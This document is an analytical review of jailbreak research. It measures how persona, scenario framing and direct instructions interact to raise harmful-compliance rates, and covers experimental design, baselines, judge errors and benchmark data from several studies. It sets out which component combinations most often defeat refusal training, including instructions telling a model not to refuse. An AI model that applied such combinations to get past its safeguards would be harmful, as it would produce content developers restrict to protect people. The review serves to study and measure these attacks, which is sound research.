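# How combining jailbreak prompt components changes attack success on language models

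## What are the components of a jailbreak prompt?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer's policy forbids. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn some things from their training text that could help a person do harm, so developers train them to decline certain requests. People who want an answer anyway often surround the request with other text, such as a character for the model to play, a story, or rules for the reply. Each separable part of that text is a component. Researchers have begun to measure what each component contributes and how the components affect one another.

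### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse harmful prompts is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model that already predicts text well and trains it further on example prompts paired with the replies it should give. If some of these examples pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse similar prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5% of the training pairs, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers usually then add a stage that rewards the model for preferred replies.

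A model trained this way learns from examples which prompts to refuse, so a prompt's wording can matter as much as its meaning. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse, for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more explicit about the purpose.

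For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the emphasis of safety training from the request to the reply. During training, each reply to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe reply has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this method improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and left it about the same on openly malicious ones.

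*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters. The goal was refusal that does not depend on a few fragile parts of the network, does not reduce general ability, and can be corrected by developers with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. The training method also changed how the models computed refusal internally, so a result from one model may not apply to another.

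### Why the surrounding text matters

The usual explanation of why jailbreaks work comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways for safety training to fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set those aims against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied data than its safety training covers, so it may understand kinds of prompts that the safety training missed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as safety training overfitting to the patterns it contained. Both ideas are plausible, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for failure are not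 well enough understood.

Role play is one component of jailbreak prompts. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) point out in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* that the harmful request can be stated openly, while ordinary language around it leads the model to comply instead of refusing. Some developers deliberately train models to adopt roles, and many harmless users want them to, so making a model refuse all role play would block much legitimate use along with the attack.

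### The five components

A *persona* is a character or professional role that the user asks the model to answer as. In *scenario framing*, the user places the request inside a story, an exercise or a professional situation, and asks the model to treat its answer as part of it.

*Direct instructions* tell the model what task to do, what rules to follow and what format to use. Some only specify a format, while others tell the model not to refuse.

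*Demonstrations* are example exchanges placed in the prompt. They can show the model how to respond without stating a rule.

A *reasoning cue* asks for step-by-step reasoning or imitates it. It differs from thinking mode, a setting in which a model trained to reason writes out its reasoning before answering, whatever the prompt contains.

These divisions are a convenience, and researchers draw them differently. In *JailbreakLens*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) classified the sentences in a collection of early jailbreak prompts into eight types. One is just the placeholder for the request. Three correspond roughly to components described here: subject descriptions to persona, scene introductions to scenario framing, and dialogue examples to demonstrations. The other four (tasks, output formats, prohibitions and reminders) count as direct instructions here. *JailbreakLens* has no separate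 type for reasoning cues.

Of the 530 sentences they counted in prompts that used a character role, 208 described the subject, 199 were direct instructions of one kind or another, and only eight were dialogue examples. An attack named after its persona can thus contain about as much instruction as character description, and a success rate for the whole prompt doesn't show how much each contributed. The counts come from prompts people wrote in 2023 and provide little evidence about what worked.

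Chowdhury and colleagues divide their prompts into three segments: a persona with a description of the assignment, a scenario, and a closing block of task, rules and output instructions. They note that any effect they measure comes from the segment as a whole. A "persona effect" in one study may therefore include the effect of sentences that would count as instructions in another.

### Adding text, changing the request, spreading it over turns

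Some jailbreak techniques add a component to a prompt, while others alter the request itself. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 67 techniques for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, sorts them into four groups. The 21 augmentations add something, such as a persona or example exchanges, but don't carry the request themselves. The 17 transformations alter the content, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image. Attackers send the six follow-ups after the model's first reply. The 23 core strategies carry the request and can be used alone as attacks. Some of them add a story around the request, and others recast it in a different format.

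*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) makes a similar separation between contextual wrappers and obfuscation that the model has to decode. The separation matters for measurement because, when the request is left unchanged, any systematic change in the response must come from the text around it. If an attacker rewrites or encodes the request, the response may change because the model failed to recognise the request. Attacks over several turns add another factor, the model's own earlier replies. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that some multi-turn attacks link signals across branches or sessions, so a defender has to look at more than one prompt.

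Component experiments such as that of Chowdhury and colleagues test only the first case, in which text is added around an unchanged request. Skilled attackers also use other methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) took 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Of these, 19 used ciphers, and the other nine relied on role play and other techniques.

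### The requests that researchers use

To hold requests constant, researchers need a shared set of them, and AdvBench is one of the two most widely used. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 instructions covering themes such as cybercrime, threats, misinformation and dangerous or illegal acts. Papers disagree about its size because later updates brought the totals to 574 strings and 520 instructions, according to *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025). The instructions have no category labels. *UnifiedBench* (de Sá, de Senna and colleagues) reports that a language model generated the entries from a few handwritten examples.

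*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, misinformation and harassment. It also sorts them by form into 200 standard requests that stand alone as text, 100 that come with a passage of context, 100 about copyright and 110 that involve an image.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the AdvBench and HarmBench requests are full of openly alarming words that are likely to prompt a refusal. Neither set resembles what a careful attacker would write. When asked plainly, the AdvBench requests succeeded 3.86% of the time on average across the models tested, and the HarmBench requests 10.55%. These low starting rates are useful for studying components, because a component can only reverse a refusal that would otherwise have occurred.

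The repetition is a bigger concern. More than 45% of AdvBench entries are nearly identical to another entry at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at that threshold. A result on all 520 AdvBench instructions therefore rests on far fewer than 520 independent cases.

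### Combination as normal practice

People combined jailbreak techniques from early on. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorted 78 prompts from a public website into three types. The types' shares add up to almost 122% because some prompts belonged to more than one type. Builders of test sets now combine tactics on purpose. For WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, its creators applied two to seven tactics seen in real use to each plain request (*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, 2026).

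The fullest record of people doing this by hand comes from *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. The nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased or dangerous content to extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, with about three adversarial prompts in each, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

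The researchers then labelled every conversation by hand, using a scheme of seven families of technique. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which maps this scheme onto its own, classes most of the 31 subcategories as prompt construction and a few as turn structure. Most conversations carried several labels. Role play appeared in combined attacks 331 times, ahead of instructions to disregard earlier rules (244) and harmless-looking contexts (240). The technique students most often used alone was a harmless-looking context, at only 51 times.

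| Family of technique | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ready-made automatic triggers (outside the seven families) | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Planted examples, false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distracting or overloading the model | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
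| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privilege | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

The table does not establish which techniques work best, or that techniques raise success considerably. Giarrusso and colleagues draw the second conclusion from the low rate in the last row, and they may well be right. One problem is that the rows overlap. They add up to 2,457 entries for 1,364 conversations, so a single success can count towards several families.

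The students also chose their own techniques, and the tasks were not equally hard. The task of getting past an arbitrary restriction had a success rate of 48%, so any technique that students favoured on it would look effective even if it contributed nothing. The figures could also be misleading if students added techniques only after simpler attempts had failed, or if more skilled students preferred particular techniques.

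It is also hard to tell how much each technique contributes to a pair. Dictating how the answer should begin had a success rate of 31.1% in combined attacks. The most successful pair combined that technique with a mixture of legitimate and harmful goals, and it worked in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%. The second technique may have added nothing, or it may have helped on tasks where the first would have done badly alone. To find out, a researcher has to choose which components go into each prompt and test the same request with and without them.

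## How can an experiment tell whether two components interact?

Call the two components A and B. A researcher takes a set of harmful requests and puts each one to the model in four versions: as it stands, with A added, with B added, and with both. Each version has its own success rate. A's effect alone is rate(A) − rate(neither), and its effect given B is rate(AB) − rate(B). If A adds the same amount in both cases, the components do not interact. Otherwise, the interaction is the difference between A's effect given B and its effect alone:

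interaction = rate(AB) − rate(A) − rate(B) + rate(neither)

The formula is symmetric in A and B, so adding A changes B's effect by the same amount that adding B changes A's. A positive interaction therefore doesn't show that one component is the main cause of the attack's success and the other only strengthens its effect.

Suppose an attack succeeds 2% of the time with neither component, 10% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 38% with both. Adding A raises the success rate by 8 percentage points for the plain request but by 28 points for a prompt that already contains B. The interaction is 38 − 10 − 10 + 2, or +20 points.

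### Removing parts from a full prompt

A smaller experiment starts with the complete prompt and removes one component at a time. In the example, removing either component lowers success from 38% to 10%, a loss of 28 points. Crediting each component with 28 points would be a mistake, because the total would be 56 points and the two together raised success by only 36.

Removing a component can also make it look useless when it isn't. Suppose A alone, B alone, and the two together all reached 38%. Removing either one from the pair would change nothing, although each is enough to produce the whole effect.

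Also testing the plain request fixes this for two components, because it supplies the missing fourth rate, but it is not enough for three. Removing one component at a time from ABC gives rates for ABC, AB, AC and BC. Calculating how A and B interact when C is present also requires the rate for C alone, and every other two-way interaction requires at least one single-component rate.

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. The number of prompt versions doubles with each added component, so two components require four versions, three require eight and five require 32. Chowdhury and colleagues tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and closing instructions. From eight success rates, a researcher can calculate the interaction between any two components twice, once without the third and once with it. If the two results differ, there is a three-way interaction,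 and a single figure for how the two components combine would be misleading.

### Three baselines for the same result

The formula above uses one of several possible baselines, in which the gains from components that don't interact add up. Adding the two 8-point gains to the starting rate of 2% predicts a success rate of 18% for the pair.

Another baseline treats the components as independent chances to get past refusal. The plain request fails 98% of the time and the request with A fails 90% of the time, so about 91.8% of the failures remain when A is added. If B independently has the same effect, the failure rate with both is 0.98 × 0.918 × 0.918, or about 83%, and the predicted success rate is about 17%.

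The third baseline uses odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds are 2/98 for the plain request and 10/90 with one component, so one component multiplies the odds by about 5.4. Multiplying by 5.4 twice, once for each component, gives odds of about 0.6, or a success rate of about 38%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds (log-odds), because it turns this multiplication into addition.

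| Baseline | Predicted success with both | Observed minus predicted | Reading of the 38% result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Add the gains | 18% | +20 points | Synergy |
| Independent chances | about 17% | about +21 points | Synergy |
| Add the log-odds | about 38% | about 0 | No interaction |

Different baselines suit different purposes. Adding the gains suits a developer who wants to know how many extra harmful answers a combination produces per hundred requests. Treating the components as independent chances of success makes sense if they work in unrelated ways. The log-odds baseline fits a model with an underlying tendency to comply that each component increases. An increase of a given size in that tendency changes more answers when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near 2%. A study that reports all four rates lets readers apply any of these baselines.

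Two components that show no interaction on the log-odds scale can still succeed together on requests that fail with either one alone. Suppose the example comes from 100 requests and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The plain version succeeds on 2 requests, the version with A on 10 and the version with B on 10, so at most 22 requests succeed in at least one of these versions. The version with both components succeeds on 38, so at least 16 requests produce a harmful answer only when both are present.

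### Beating the better member

Some researchers use a weaker rule, which counts a pair as synergistic if it outperforms the better of its two components. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 132 ordered pairs of techniques that rewrite a request. In the invented example, where the better component succeeds 10% of the time, a pair that reached 12% would count as synergistic even though adding the gains predicts 18%.

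The rule can also reject a pair with a positive interaction. If attacks succeed 10% of the time with A alone, 0% with B alone and 2% with neither, the additive prediction is 8%. A pair that reached 9% would beat that prediction and still fail the rule. The rule is useful for deciding whether an attacker would gain by using both techniques, but it doesn't test whether they interact.

Bugnot and colleagues also calculated each pair's success rate only from prompts in which both rewrites had survived, but took the single-technique rates from all 520 requests. If the rewrites survive more often on easy requests, a pair can succeed more often than either technique alone without any synergy. A fair comparison uses the same requests for the pair and for each technique alone.

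### Ceiling effects

The 100% limit on success rates distorts measured interactions between strong components. Suppose a prompt succeeds 2% of the time with neither component and 70% of the time with either one alone. Adding both gains to the baseline predicts 138% for the pair. Even if the pair succeeded every time, the interaction would be 100 − 70 − 70 + 2, or −38 points. The components would appear to interfere with each other because the limit left too little room for the second one to show its full effect.

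Changing the baseline avoids the impossible prediction, but different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. If the pair succeeds 95% of the time, the independence baseline predicts about 91%, which suggests slight synergy. The log-odds baseline predicts more than 99%, which suggests interference. Rates this close to 100% also depend on very few failures, so a handful of answers could change the conclusion. It is better to choose requests and models for which each component alone still leaves many refusals.

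### Order, length and harmless requests

A combination is defined by the order of its components as well as by which ones it includes. In the experiment by Bugnot and colleagues, the second technique rewrites the output of the first, so reversing the pair produces a different prompt. For example, when character scrambling came first, most pairs yielded no prompts in which both changes survived. Components that are separate passages of text can also be reordered. Chowdhury and colleagues kept the order fixed, which makes their comparisons cleaner but means that the interactions they measured apply only to that order.

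Length is harder to separate from the components. A prompt with two components is normally longer than a prompt with one, and the extra text might affect refusal regardless of its content. If each additional word had the same small effect, length would inflate the separate effects of A and B but not their additive interaction. If refusal weakened only beyond a certain length, the combined prompt might be the only one long enough, and the result would look like synergy. Researchers can check for this by replacing a missing component with neutral text of similar length. Chowdhury and colleagues deleted components without replacing them, so length may account for part of their effects.

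A component might make a model refuse more of everything, or give muddled answers to everything, rather than change how it treats harmful requests. To check for this, Chowdhury and colleagues matched each harmful request with a benign one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and tested both with every combination of components.

In the check, when one set of harmless requests was combined with a security-exercise scenario and closing instructions but no persona, the judge labelled about 31% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies as harmful compliance and only 14% as useful, safe help. Some of the harmful content must therefore come from the surrounding text, which itself asks for attack-related material. One of the harmless counterparts was still harmful and another was garbled, but removing those two pairs barely changed the results.

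### Errors by the judge

All these calculations depend on correct labels for the replies. A study may produce thousands of replies, so researchers usually label them automatically, using a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a general language model with written criteria.

Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases can mistake a failed jailbreak for a successful one. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and it instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children. The reply didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase, so the method counted it as a successful jailbreak. Language-model judges can also fail on replies that share a topic with the request but don't answer it. When asked how to mine cryptocurrency secretly on other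 people's devices, a model explained how to investigate a compromised wallet, and the judge counted that as a success.

Changing the judge model moved one automated attack's reported success rate from 6% to 88%. The judge also guided the attack while it ran, so each judge scored different replies, and labelling error doesn't explain the whole gap. Davis and colleagues propose inferring the request from the reply alone, then checking whether the inferred request is closer to the original than to a set of similar decoys. With this method, the gap between judges on the same attack fell to 12 percentage points, but the method misses many genuine successes.

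Bin Safi (2026) ran a cleaner test in *The Missing Compliance Class*, giving the same 900 replies to eight judges, which labelled each one as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Across judges, the share labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, while the share not labelled refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%. The three smallest conventional models, with eight or nine billion parameters, labelled most of the compliant answers as evasion. Overall agreement can hide this failure. On a second set of 900 replies, one of the small judges labelled no replies compliant but still agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time, because most of the replies were refusals.

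Judging errors are a particular concern for studies of components because they varied with the text around the request. The reference judge found 26 compliant answers to prompts with fictional framing. Two small judges labelled none of them compliant, while a larger one labelled all 26 compliant. Another small judge caught only 53 of 152 compliant answers overall, but 8 of 10 when the prompts used demonstrations. The reference judge was itself a language model and may have been too cautious about labelling replies compliant. Human volunteers who checked a small sample found about 27% of replies compliant, after weighting to represent the full set, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge.

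If a judge misses successes and raises false alarms at the same rates in all four cells, its errors shrink the measured interaction but don't reverse its sign, provided the judge does better than chance. For example, if it misses half of all successes and raises no false alarms, the hypothetical rates become 1%, 5%, 5% and 19%, and the interaction shrinks from +20 points to +10.

Judging errors that depend on a component can make two components appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the true success rates are 2% with neither component, 10% with A alone, 10% with B alone and 18% with both, so the gains add exactly. If A is a fictional scenario and the judge misses half of the successes only when A is present, the measured rates are 2%, 5%, 10% and 9%. The measured interaction is then −4 points, and the pair appears to do worse than B alone.

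The small judges in Bin Safi's comparison missed successes, but other judges report too many. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful, then tested four other judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their accuracy was often close to chance and depended on the combination of attack and target model. Even when the judges nearly all agreed, they were not reliably right. Because one judge had already flagged every reply, these results describe difficult cases, not performance on ordinary refusals.

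A judge's accuracy on one dataset may be a poor guide to its accuracy in a component experiment. Bugnot and colleagues' safety judge was 94.35% accurate on a public collection of labelled outputs, but it may not have been as accurate on replies to every pair of techniques. A more direct check is to have people label a sample of replies from each cell without knowing which components were in the prompt.

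Researchers can also check how much their result depends on doubtful labels. In the eight-way experiment, the judge marked 9,302 of 58,496 replies as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated that changing those labels, and those for replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, could reverse the sign of the interactions they measured. This test is deliberately extreme, since real errors are unlikely to all push the result in the same direction. Still, it leaves the large effects of adding a component more secure than the finer comparison between those effects.

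### Refusal and harmful compliance

A reply that isn't a refusal may still contain no harmful help, since it may be off-topic, empty, incoherent or a safe discussion of the subject. Bin Safi's set included 100 prompts with encoded requests. The reference judge labelled 99 of the replies as non-refusals and none as compliant. A study that counted every non-refusal as a success would report 99 successes on these prompts, even though the judge found no harmful answers.

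A comparison between combinations can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. Chowdhury and colleagues found refusal rates of about 24% for both persona with scenario and scenario with instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first pair and 65.8% for the second. The instructions may have helped the model give a substantive answer when it didn't refuse. Researchers need to calculate the interaction separately for each outcome, since a component can affect one more than the other.

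### Apparent synergy by chance

An interaction estimate combines four measured rates, so it is less precise than any one of them. If the invented example came from 100 requests and the errors in the four cells were independent, the 95% interval around the +20-point interaction would be about +7 to +33. Near-duplicate requests would make the true uncertainty larger.

Models and judges also vary from run to run. Fraser and colleagues, cited in *The Great Pretender* (2026), found that safety scores were surprisingly sensitive to random variation and trivial changes in procedure, and concluded that reliable estimates need several runs. Bin Safi had the reference judge label the first 900 replies three times, and its labels differed on about 12% of them. Most of those differences cancelled out in the overall rate, but they matter more in a comparison with only 100 replies for each type of prompt.

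The problem grows when researchers test many pairs. Suppose a researcher tests 132 pairs at the usual 5% level and none of them has a real interaction. About seven will look significant by chance, and roughly half of those will look like synergy.

The better-member rule without a significance test is far more permissive. If a pair and its two members all have the same true success rate, each has about a one-in-three chance of scoring highest. As many as 44 of 132 pairs could then pass with no real advantage. The number would be lower if most combinations did worse than their better member, and slightly lower with ties. Bugnot and colleagues report no significance tests for their pairs, so chance could account for some of the narrow wins.

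One remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 132 gives about 0.04% for each test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests below 5% but will miss modest interactions. Another is to pick promising pairs using one set of requests and test only those pairs on a new set.

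## How do persona, scenario and direct instructions act together?

### Early combined attacks

Researchers noticed early on that jailbreak prompts with several components often work better than prompts with one. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested about 30 jailbreak methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all from early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' safety tests and labelled the replies by hand.

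The simplest combination tested joined an encoded request with two direct instructions, both of which relied on competing objectives. On GPT-4, each used alone, the two instructions succeeded 22% and 25% of the time and the encoding 34%, while all three together succeeded 56% of the time. On Claude, the instructions succeeded 0% and 16% of the time and the encoding 38%, while the combination succeeded 66% of the time.

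Only the Claude result looks like synergy. Plain requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Given those baselines, if the three parts worked independently, combining them would succeed about 59% of the time on GPT-4, close to the 56% observed. The same calculation predicts about 48% for Claude, which is 18 points too low, but that gap is only about six of the 32 requests. Wei and colleagues also didn't test the parts in pairs, so their results can't show which parts affected each other.

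Adding an instruction about writing style raised success to 69% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. With further requirements for content and format, success rose to 94% on GPT-4 but fell to 81% on Claude. On 317 new requests, these two combinations succeeded between 86% and 93% of the time.

The same experiment also checked whether prompt length mattered. Wei and colleagues rewrote a set of rules that discouraged refusal so that it encouraged refusal, keeping the length about the same. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero, so the original rules must have worked because of what they told the model to do.

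Results for role play varied the most between models. One popular prompt, which combined a persona with detailed instructions, succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and 0% with Claude. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless question placed inside these prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo was vulnerable to role play but resisted the combinations with encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't interpret them.

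### Removing parts of a role-play prompt

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 448 jailbreak prompts from websites and forums on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2. The 37 prompts that combined several strategies had the highest average success rate, at 29%. Prompts that asked the model to simulate another AI averaged 27%, and other role-play prompts averaged 24%. These differences are small, and the prompts also differed in many other ways, including length.

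Yu and colleagues took the most successful of the four prompts that worked consistently across all three models and changed it one part at a time. Removing either the words that stressed the persona's lack of scruples or the statements that the character never refuses cut the success rate by almost half. Shortening these passages lowered it less than removing them. Renaming the characters made the least difference.

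Yu and colleagues never removed both the instructions and the emphasis on the persona's character at once, so the two may have worked separately or each may have depended on the other. Their results therefore don't establish that each accounts for half of the prompt's success. Removing the emphasis also left the persona itself in place, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of having a persona.

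The test also covered only requests for misinformation, the type on which the collected prompts succeeded most often. Human annotators counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing useful. That probably explains why removing the demand for detail barely changed the success rate, although it made the most harmful replies less detailed.

### Combined attacks on later models

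All of these models are now old. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, most of them newer, on 630 questions covering 76 types of crime. Its attacks included three combinations modelled on those in *Jailbroken*, and a language model scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5. Of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most vulnerable across all the attacks, and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini were the most robust. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B, scored little higher under any single-prompt attack than on plain questions.

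Tseng and colleagues compared models and types of crime, so they tested each combination only as a whole. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is further from anything in the model's safety training. To test this, researchers need success rates for the separate components and for their combinations on the same requests.

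### All eight combinations

Chowdhury and colleagues measured those rates for persona, scenario framing and direct instructions. They wrote four wrappers, or sets of text to place around a request, each containing all three components. The wrappers were set in academic research, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical analysis. They then tested every combination of components on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests.

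The first three models were Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B from Google and Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba. The table gives averages over these three models, both sets of requests and all four wrappers. The averages weight HarmBench and AdvBench equally, although HarmBench supplied fewer requests.

| Components around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
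| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Alone, the persona raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 percentage points, the scenario by 5.4 and the direct instructions by 12.5, a total of about 22. Together, they raised it by 66 points.

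The next table shows how many points each component added in each context.

| Component added | To the plain request | To a prompt with one other component | To a prompt with both others |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Persona | +3.7 | +31.2 with scenario, +24.5 with instructions | +14.4 |
| Scenario | +5.4 | +32.9 with persona, +39.4 with instructions | +29.3 |
| Instructions | +12.5 | +33.3 with persona, +46.5 with scenario | +29.7 |

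All three components had their smallest effect on the plain request and their largest when exactly one other component was present. The measured effect of a component therefore depends on which prompts are compared. Adding the persona to the plain request hardly changed attack success, while adding it to a scenario raised success by 31 points and removing it from the complete prompt lowered success by 14 points.

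One way to divide the 66-point gain among the three components is to average each one's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them. By this method, the instructions account for about 27 points, the scenario for 24 and the persona for 15. These averages help rank the components, but they don't predict what any component will do in a particular prompt.

### Scenario and instructions

Scenario and instructions were the strongest pair. Their interaction was +34.0 points without a persona (65.8 − 19.3 − 26.4 + 13.9) and −3.5 points with one (80.2 − 50.5 − 50.9 + 17.7). On the log-odds scale, the interactions were about +1.3 and −0.2.

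Scenario and instructions together produced 65.8% harmful compliance, more than any of three baselines predicts if the two don't interact. Adding their separate gains predicts 31.8%, treating them as independent chances predicts 31.0%, and adding their log-odds predicts about 35%.

Whether the interaction is negative depends on the baseline. With a persona present, adding the gains predicts 83.7% and adding the log-odds predicts about 83%, both slightly above the observed 80.2%. Treating the components as independent chances predicts 70.5%, so the same result would count as synergy. It is safer to conclude that the strong interaction disappears when a persona is present than that the components start to interfere with each other.

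The other two pairs followed the same pattern. The interaction between persona and scenario was +27.4 points without instructions and −10.1 with them. The interaction between persona and instructions was +20.7 points without a scenario and −16.8 with one. So any two components reinforced each other, and the third added less than expected from the earlier gains.

Part of this decline may be a ceiling effect. For the first three models, harmful compliance rose from about 2% to 89% on AdvBench requests and from about 26% to 71% on HarmBench requests, so a third component had little room to raise the AdvBench rate further. The log-odds figures are also approximate because the averages combine both sets of requests, and the log-odds of an average rate differ from the average of the separate log-odds.

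The attack paper *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar jump on six models. The scenario succeeded 4% to 10% of the time without tailored instructions and 94% to 99% of the time with them. The paper does not give a rate for the instructions alone, so we cannot tell how much of the jump comes from the interaction between scenario and instructions.

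### Fewer refusals, more harmful answers

The components also differed in how the model replied when it stopped refusing. Used alone, the scenario reduced refusals by 14.0 points and the instructions by 13.4. Nearly all the refusals removed by the instructions became harmful answers, while more than half of those removed by the scenario became "other" replies, such as safe discussion, off-topic text or fragments with too little detail to help anyone.

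Persona and scenario together produced the most replies of this kind, at 25.8%. When Chowdhury and colleagues added instructions to that pair, refusals fell by 19 points and other replies by 10, while harmful compliance rose by 30. The instructions told the model what to produce, so they may have both prevented refusals and turned some vague replies into harmful ones.

Scenario and instructions interacted most for harmful compliance, but persona and scenario interacted most for refusal. Persona and scenario together reduced refusals by 35.7 points more than their separate effects would predict, compared with 26.9 points for scenario and instructions.

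When a persona is present, adding the separate effects of scenario and instructions predicts a refusal rate of −9.4%, which is impossible. Any possible rate, including the observed 4.4%, is higher than that and would look like interference. The log-odds baseline avoids this problem and gives an interaction of about −0.5, which means the two components together reduced refusals more than expected. The same pair in the same context can therefore show synergy in preventing refusals and slight interference in producing harmful answers.

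A persona can greatly reduce refusals while barely increasing harmful answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported that on AdvBench, an automatically optimised persona alone nearly eliminated GPT-4o's refusals but raised harmful answers only from 3.7% to 4.4%. They reported gains of 10–20% when they combined such personas with other attacks.

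### Adding a fourth model

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran the eight combinations on Qwen3-14B, a newer Alibaba model, with thinking mode off. Across all four models, the interaction between scenario and instructions was +35.0 points without a persona (95% interval +32.9 to +37.0) and −9.2 points with one (−11.4 to −6.9).

Adding Qwen3 accounts for almost all of the change from −3.5 to −9.2. For the four-model average to fall that far, Qwen3's own interaction with a persona present must have been about −26 points. Qwen3 was also the model closest to the 100% ceiling, with harmful compliance of 97.3% on AdvBench and 86.0% on HarmBench when all three components were present. The negative average is therefore weak evidence of how the components would combine in a model that still refused many of these requests.

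Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the requests, so they show only how much the estimates might change with other requests of the same kind. The intervals look precise because they leave out mistakes by the judge and variation across other models and wrappers.

### Uncertain labels

Of the 9,302 replies with uncertain labels, the judge had classed 8,001 as harmful compliance, so most of the doubt was about whether a reply was harmful enough to count.

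The table gives the limits that Chowdhury and colleagues calculated in their worst-case relabelling test. The first set of limits allows every "other" reply to count as harmful or not. The second set also allows every uncertain label to change.

| Effect on harmful compliance, four models | Estimate | If "other" labels change | If uncertain labels change too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adding scenario to instructions | +38.4 | +30.3 to +47.7 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
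| Adding instructions to scenario | +53.7 | +38.3 to +63.0 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding persona to both | +12.4 | +3.1 to +26.0 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Scenario–instruction interaction, no persona | +35.0 | +11.4 to +51.8 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Scenario–instruction interaction, with persona | −9.2 | −41.8 to +12.4 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

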